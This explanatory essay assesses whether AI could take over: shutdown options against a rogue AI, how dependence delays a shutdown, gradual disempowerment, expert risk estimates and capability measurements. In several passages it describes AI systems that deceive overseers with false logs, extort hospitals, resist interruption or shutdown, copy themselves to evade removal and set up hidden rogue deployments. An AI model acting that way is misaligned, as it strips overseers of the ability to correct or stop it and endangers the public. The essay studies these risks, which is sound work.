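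The evidence does not support the much larger claim that current AI systems could take lasting control of the internet. The biggest known botnets had a fraction of 1% as many devices as are connected today. No published test has shown AI agents keeping control of a network while skilled people tried to remove them. Such a test would do more to settle the argument between Amodei and his critics than another test on an undefended range. The sceptics' replies do not refute Amodei, because the period he gave runs until September 2027 and Zero Energy fell sooner than its builders expected.

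None of these tests supports the idea that AI systems could rule over states. A swarm that controlled millions of computers could demand money or threaten blackouts, but a government would obey only if it feared losing its computers more than giving in.

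## Does dependence make a dangerous AI harder to switch off or overrule?

A government facing such a threat could first try to switch the AI off. Eric Schmidt relied on this in his old reply to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and in 2017 Scientific American added that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had developed the concept of an off switch, the "big red button". The research behind it, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, dealt with machines that learn from rewards. Interruptions can reduce the reward such a machine receives, so it may learn to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to remove that incentive in some kinds of learning. Their work does not help if the people in charge depend on the machine too much to switch it off.

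### From one model to the whole internet

Turning the computers off could mean stopping a single model, closing a company's data centres, or cutting off networks or electricity across whole countries.

| Action | Who could do it | What it would cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one model | Its developer | Customers have to use another model | Copies on machines the developer does not control |
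| Close a company's data centres | The company, or a court that orders it to | Every other service in the buildings stops too | Unknown sites, legal delay |
| Cut a region's electricity | Grid operators | Homes, hospitals and businesses lose power | Backup generators, machines elsewhere |
| Disable the internet's address or routing systems | The organisations that run them, acting together | Payments, communications and public services fail in many countries | Stored addresses, private cables, satellites |
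| Explode nuclear weapons in space | A nuclear power | Ruined power grids and perhaps a nuclear war | Buildings that shield the equipment inside |

A developer can stop a model on its own servers by refusing to process requests. Closing a data centre is harder, even in the US, which has the most control over AI companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no US official currently has a quick, lawful way to cut off an escaped AI's electricity. If the companies involved did not cooperate, the government would realistically have to go to court. Even if the power were cut, generators might keep the machines running, as they did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

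Officials would also have to know which building to close. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places where developers train frontier models.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. The developer cannot stop the agent, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The firm could stop the agent but sees nothing wrong, because the agent has been feeding it false logs.

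Several safeguards fail together in this story. Colgan and colleagues argue that this is less improbable than it might look, because a capable AI would try to cause that combination of failures by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown. They focus on moderately dangerous systems because they expect legal obstacles to matter less in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They also doubt that cutting the power would stop an agent that could move to new machines faster than officials could find it.

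Blacking out a whole country would avoid the need to find the building where the AI runs, but it would be very expensive. The 2025 blackout cost Spain €1.6 billion in about 16 hours. At the same hourly rate, a week without power would cost about €17 billion. The real figure would probably be higher, because hospitals and phone networks would run out of generator fuel. The AI might also be running in another country, in which case the blackout would not stop it.

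In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. One option is to disable the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of this system, and nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. If all thirteen stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. But an AI could keep its own list of the numbers and keep operating.

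The United States could instead try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks. It would have to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

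Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise the search without the internet.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, because the electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools that hunt down the rogue AI's copies or use up the computing power they need are somewhat more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative.

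His pessimism applies to an AI more formidable than any that exists today. He assumes that it can function without people to maintain it, and he excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Today's systems depend on well-equipped servers that people maintain, so local measures would be more likely to work against them if someone could find the servers and was willing to act.

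### Why people would hesitate

Dependence makes an AI more disruptive to switch off. A hospital that uses an AI only to draft letters can switch it off at the slightest suspicion. If the AI also schedules operations and checks prescriptions, switching it off means cancelling appointments and calling in extra staff.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a system is dangerous, *H* is the harm it would do if left on, and *C* is the cost of switching it off. A shutdown is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. For a system that could do $10 billion of harm, the threshold depends on the cost as follows:

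| Cost of switching off | Chance of danger that would justify it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $5 billion | 50% |

Someone who would act on a one-in-a-thousand suspicion in the first case would wait for a 50% chance in the last. While they gathered more evidence, an AI could make copies or destroy records.

Greater dependence can also increase *H*, because a system with access to more of a hospital can do more damage there. If the disruption from a shutdown and the potential harm from the system both doubled, the threshold would stay the same, and a purely rational manager might hesitate no longer than before. But a real manager may hesitate longer, because the disruption is immediate and certain, and whoever orders the shutdown will have to answer for every cancelled operation. The harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall mostly on other people. One option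 is a short pause, since working on paper for an hour is far less disruptive than doing so for a week.

When many organisations use the same system, the decision to switch it off may pass to a supplier or a government, which has to weigh all their needs. Governments may also want to know who is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

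People can fail to act even when they depend very little on a system. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert about the agents' message board, although no hospital or bank relied on the test. The staff apparently underestimated the danger, which is different from recognising it but finding a shutdown too disruptive.

Users' affection for a model can also make it hard to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the flattering GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency, but the protests show that users may defend a model even when a newer one is available.

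### Withdrawals of AI in 2026

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic is the largest test so far of how quickly an organisation can stop using an AI it has built into its work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who conceded in February that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

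President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. On 5 March, the Pentagon said it had designated the company a supply-chain risk, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). According to sources cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), the military still used Claude in the war after the government had ordered agencies to phase it out.

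Smaller organisations responded faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten companies backed by one investment firm had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

The Pentagon took much longer. On 10 September, six and a half months after the announcement, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the change had "been great". He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. His department was fighting Anthropic in court, so he had a reason to play down any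 disruption.

A withdrawal in June was much faster. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the next day, Anthropic had cut off every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

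| Withdrawal | Who acted | Time taken | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in classified military systems | The customer | About 90% complete after six and a half months | The military moved to other companies' models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The developer, on government orders | About a day | All customers lost both models for nearly three weeks |
| OpenAI's research model after the Hugging Face attack | The developer | Six days or less from the alert that prompted its investigation | OpenAI lost the use of an unreleased model |

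Developers stopped their own models within days, but a customer that had built one into its systems needed months to replace it. The June order probably caused less disruption than a later one would have, because it did not apply to Anthropic's older models and customers had little time to build systems that depended on the new ones.

None of these cases fully shows what would happen in an emergency. The Pentagon objected to the limits that Anthropic wanted in its contract and had no evidence that Claude was attacking it, so it could keep using Claude while preparing a replacement. If officials had believed that Claude was sabotaging operations, they could have cut it off much sooner and accepted the disruption. The orderly replacement took six and a half months, but an emergency shutdown could be much faster. However, a military that delayed a shutdown until it had a replacement would give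 a dangerous model the same six months to act.

The Pentagon also replaced one AI with others, so its overall dependence on AI may not have fallen. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, and the military now uses several. That makes it easier to remove any one of them.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategies. A hospital might keep a second supplier for ordinary faults and a way to work without AI for worse ones. The ability to work without AI is harder to maintain, because staff have to keep practising skills they rarely use.

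### Giving up control without a fight

People could also keep the off switch but be unable to use it in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 article in Science that machines may act too fast for people to intervene, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they "really desire".

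In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from safety engineering that covers Wiener's case among others. They look for faults in an operator's beliefs about a system, the sensors that supply the information, the controls, and the delays between them. An operator with a working off switch can still lose control if the information is wrong or arrives too late.

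In his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a prediction that people would drift into relying on machines for their decisions, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". The prediction came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned his crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning. In Kaczynski's scenario, people accept the machines' decisions because they bring better results, and society eventually becomes too complicated for people to run by themselves, without the machines ever seizing power.

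Use of AI has spread quickly. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population used them, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported in September that the company alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. These figures measure use, which may fall well short of dependence. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily do without it.

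Software development at the AI companies is closer to real dependence. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that AI models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code in June, and that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as two years earlier. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) puts the share at over 90% by September, and daily output per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two output figures may not measure quite the same thing.

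Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes. If an engineer spent an hour checking a piece of code in 2024, the same hour spread over eight times as much code would leave seven and a half minutes per piece, and over 45 times as much, 80 seconds. Engineers can have another AI check the code, but then they depend on AI for the review as well as the writing. They could still stop using Claude tomorrow and write code themselves, but they would be far slower, and that delay might seem unacceptable in a race with other companies.

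Some managers also press their staff to use AI. One US defence official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which did not yet allow officials to build agents. The second official's complaint suggests that much of the government's desk work doesn't yet depend on capable AI, but that officials will want it to because it would save them time.

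### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the concern from individual decisions to whole societies. They argue that small improvements in AI could eventually cause an existential catastrophe, even if no AI attempted to seize power and no sudden breakthrough occurred. The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs, including management, art and companionship.
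2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
3. Institutions then need people less. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence over institutions beyond their votes, since they can strike, refuse orders or take their money elsewhere.
4. Losses of influence reinforce one another. For example, a company that AI largely runs might lobby for laws that suit it, while AI-generated media change what voters want.
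5. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

The third and most original step is an analogy with oil states. Rulers with large oil revenues can often ignore their citizens more easily than rulers who depend on taxes. A government that got most of its income from AI companies, and used AI for policing and administration, might find it similarly easy. Elections could continue, but officials would have less reason to respect the results.

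*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. It suggests managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are still met. Government payments could prevent the poverty, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario people might live comfortably and still have no say in how their country is run.

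One objection is that the process would probably provoke resistance long before the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes, sabotage or new laws, any of which could slow that progress. People would also have time to notice a gradual process, but they notice some slow harms for decades without stopping them, particularly when each country fears that acting alone will put it behind its competitors.

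Another objection is that people could keep their influence through ownership and law. Retired people already live on investments and pensions, and they vote. If people owned the AI companies, they could receive the profits without doing the work. But courts and governments would have to keep enforcing people's claims after they no longer needed those people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would. Ownership is also very unequal, so a few large shareholders might keep their influence while most people lost theirs.

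AI that reliably follows its users' wishes could also help people understand what is happening and defend their interests. This reliability would remove much of the danger from hostile AI, but companies would still compete. Each company's AI could faithfully advise it to replace another department with AI, and that advice could be right for every company while leaving people as a whole with less influence.

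The five steps are plausible, but most of the evidence so far concerns the first two. Governments still depend on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The US government removed a major AI supplier from its classified systems during and after a war, and made the company withdraw its two newest models within a day, so officials could still overrule an AI company. It would be more worrying if an official had wanted to remove a system and found that nobody could do its work.

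### Would an AI destroy what it runs on?

Dependence also constrains an AI, which needs power, networks and repairs. An AI that planned to keep running would have a reason not to destroy the grid or the factories that make its chips, and it would have more to gain from threatening a blackout than from causing one.

People who want to attack the AI face the same problem. Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's plans than to humanity's efforts to survive. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, people might destroy the power and communications they needed to fight it. Either side might therefore hold back to avoid harming itself.

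A model stops as soon as its servers lose power, whereas a person can live without electricity for days. But a blackout can kill patients, and the model can run again afterwards. Its weights can stay on a disk through a blackout of any length, and many servers restart their programs automatically when the power returns. An AI with copies in several countries could also black out one country and keep running in the others, so its dependence on electricity protects the world's grid as a whole much better than any one country's.

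The restraint would also fail if the AI did not need to survive, either because its goal would take only a few hours or because a person had told it to do as much damage as possible. The agents that volunteered for potentially fatal experiments during the Hugging Face attack show that self-preservation does not always come first. An AI that expected people to delete it soon would also lose nothing by attacking the grid before they did. Officials who plan a shutdown therefore have a reason to keep it secret, which is difficult if the AI can read their email.

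An AI could also accidentally destroy something it needs. In early July, OpenAI's agents knocked out the service that carried their messages, although they had good reason to keep it working. A swarm of agents competing for computing power, or testing commands on a power station it did not understand, could accidentally knock out a power grid.

Dependence on people would no longer restrain an AI if machines could make and maintain everything it needed. An AI with its own power stations, repair robots and chip factories could destroy everyone else's and keep running. No AI has anything like this in 2026.

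## How likely do experts think a takeover is, and how long might "for now" last?

Experts agree much more about today's AI than about AI ten years from now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the July 2026 document, quotes a "broad consensus" that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. It found no such agreement on how likely one would be later.

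Evan Hubinger similarly considers the risk from existing models low, but estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He posted the estimate on 9 September in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger worries about systems that could improve themselves until they far surpass people, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning them.

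### Who estimated what

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected estimates from several prominent people after Hubinger's post. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table lists these estimates alongside the results of three group exercises, which the following sections explain.

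| Whose judgement | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | Three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None stated | 10–20% |
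| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
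| Proven forecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

None of these figures is an estimate of a takeover. An AI could take over and keep people alive to work under its rule, while a terrorist group could cause extinction by using AI to design a virus, without any AI taking over. "Permanent and severe disempowerment" comes closest to a takeover, but it could also describe people gradually giving up control voluntarily.

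Loss of control is broader still, so it must be at least as likely as a takeover, and could be many times more likely.

These estimates depend on the periods and conditions they cover as much as on the events they describe. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. If he thought they had an even chance of acting, and that acting would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave Axios's readers no percentage. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, but that leaves open whether or when anyone will build it that way.

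*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It also warns that people define "doom" differently, so an average of the estimates would not be the probability of any particular event.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey in the table is out of date because researchers answered it before AI agents could do much useful work, but papers published in 2026 still use it for comparison. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question quoted above. The mean answer was three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

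Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the view that asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey used four different questions about outcomes like extinction, with a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. It also rejects the suggestion that uninterested people dropped out, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the last one.

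The question with the 10% median was only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. That cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the inconsistency suggests that the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

Researchers at University College London later asked open-ended questions instead. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, gives the result in its title. Even if the figure is right, it does not contradict the earlier survey, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still mention disinformation or job losses first when asked about the dangers of AI.

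Who answers makes an even bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject to a slightly changed version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The changed wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already. The 59 summit attendees, who were leaders and thinkers in existential risk, were probably worried already too.

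*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. Almost all the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Models learn from what people write, so their answers are better evidence of what people have published about the risk than of the risk itself.

### Specialists and proven forecasters

AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various catastrophes and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about world events. They spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another in teams. Even so, the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

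The superforecasters' record on other subjects is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but both groups badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on such near-term questions and their views on extinction risk.

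In a smaller project in 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But the two groups gave similar chances of some extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

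The project also looked for questions whose answers might change people's minds before 2030. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Tests in 2026 have shown some of these abilities in simplified conditions, but no evaluator has shown all of them together against real opponents.

Gold (2026) objects to putting numbers on AI existential risk in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert measurement. He is right that nobody can check these numbers the way they can check a weather forecast, but the numbers still show how strongly someone believes something, and "more than 10%" is much clearer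 than "a serious risk". According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 0.1% in the first year. The chance that one has happened by a later year depends on how the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | By the end of year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
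|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Doubles every year | 0.1% | 3% | 72% |

Each figure is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding a takeover in each year. If the risk stays constant, the ten-year figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If it doubles every year, the risk in the tenth year alone is 51.2%, and most of the total comes from the last three years.

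Hubinger's estimate can be read the same way, although it concerns extinction. A constant risk of about 1% a year would give 10% over a decade. So would a risk that started at about one in 10,000 in the first year and doubled every year, reaching about 5% in the tenth. The second pattern fits his view that existing models pose little risk.

A few years without a takeover would be weak evidence about whether the risk is constant or doubling every year. The chance of seeing no takeover in five years would be 99.5% in the first case and 97% in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure something that changes sooner, such as what AI systems can do.

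The risk need not double. Better security or alignment could reduce it, and a frightening incident might lead governments to slow development. The illustration shows only that the rate of change can matter far more than the starting figure.

### Measuring the pace

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of that pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the AI can work unsupervised for 12 hours. The human times are probably too long, because the people timed knew less about each task than someone who does the same work every day.

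The measurements rose faster than Ajeya Cotra expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software work "much too conservative".

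However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to test the model properly. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it included 31 that took people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their latest update that the relevant abilities are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

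The horizons also depend on how METR converts human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs, but above that length, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and also noted that METR may have used stronger human testers for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the rate of growth.

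Data from inside the companies suggest slower progress on ordinary work. Naam cites an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. His critics reply that the index behind the extrapolation may be unsuitable, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

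OpenAI's reports contain evidence for both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. So an agent can succeed at some very long tasks and still fail at many shorter ones.

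Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. She tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up, although it had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, forecasts based on past trends may underestimate future progress.

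None of these measurements predicts when a takeover might happen. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart covers programming and AI research and does not measure the likelihood of a takeover. A model could double the length of the tasks it can complete in those fields and still be poor at hiding from investigators.

### The case for slower change

The most developed argument for a long "for now" is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and changing organisations to use those products as separate processes, the last of them much slower. They expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further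 where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. People can limit that power by restricting access, monitoring what systems do and using other controls, as they do with other risky technologies. And they doubt that any AI will be vastly better than trained people at predicting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would struggle to manipulate people well enough to take over without an army.

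Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption gives more reason to doubt that AI will rule states within a few years than to doubt that a rogue deployment could happen inside an AI company. Slow adoption helps explain why the armed forces still have few weapons that an AI could command. But AI companies adopt their own systems very quickly, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Slow adoption also doesn't protect a company from outside attack, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for that company to adopt them.

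In November 2025 the two men published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from superhuman coding to superintelligence within months during 2027. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years, but they disagreed about how soon it was likely to arrive.

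Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests behind METR's November 2026 results and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. He also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The results fit his view so far, but they do not show how long models' weakness on open-ended tasks will last.

### Predictions that 2027 can test

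| Prediction | When it falls due | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company (Cotra) | End of February 2027 | A realistic exercise in which investigators try to find and remove one |
| A swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet (Amodei) | March to September 2027 | Tests of whether agents can hold defended networks |
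| Superhuman coding, superhuman AI research and superintelligence arrive within months of each other (*AI 2027*) | During 2027 | Whether AI still needs people to direct its research |

Cotra's six-month estimate, made in late August, is the shortest and most specific. It fits what METR expected in the spring, which was that rogue deployments would soon become more robust. Cotra works at METR, so the two forecasts are not independent, but METR also has the access needed to check them. Her timing will have been too pessimistic if METR finds in its planned second assessment that investigators can still remove rogue agents easily. If they cannot, one of the main reasons for judging a takeover unlikely will no longer hold.

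*AI 2027* looks the most likely to miss its date. Naam calculates that its original scenario implies task lengths more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google report from their own work. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and even that system is supposed to work under human supervision.

Amodei's warning will be harder to settle, because an AI swarm might be capable of seizing the internet but never try to. Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036, so nobody can check it in 2027.
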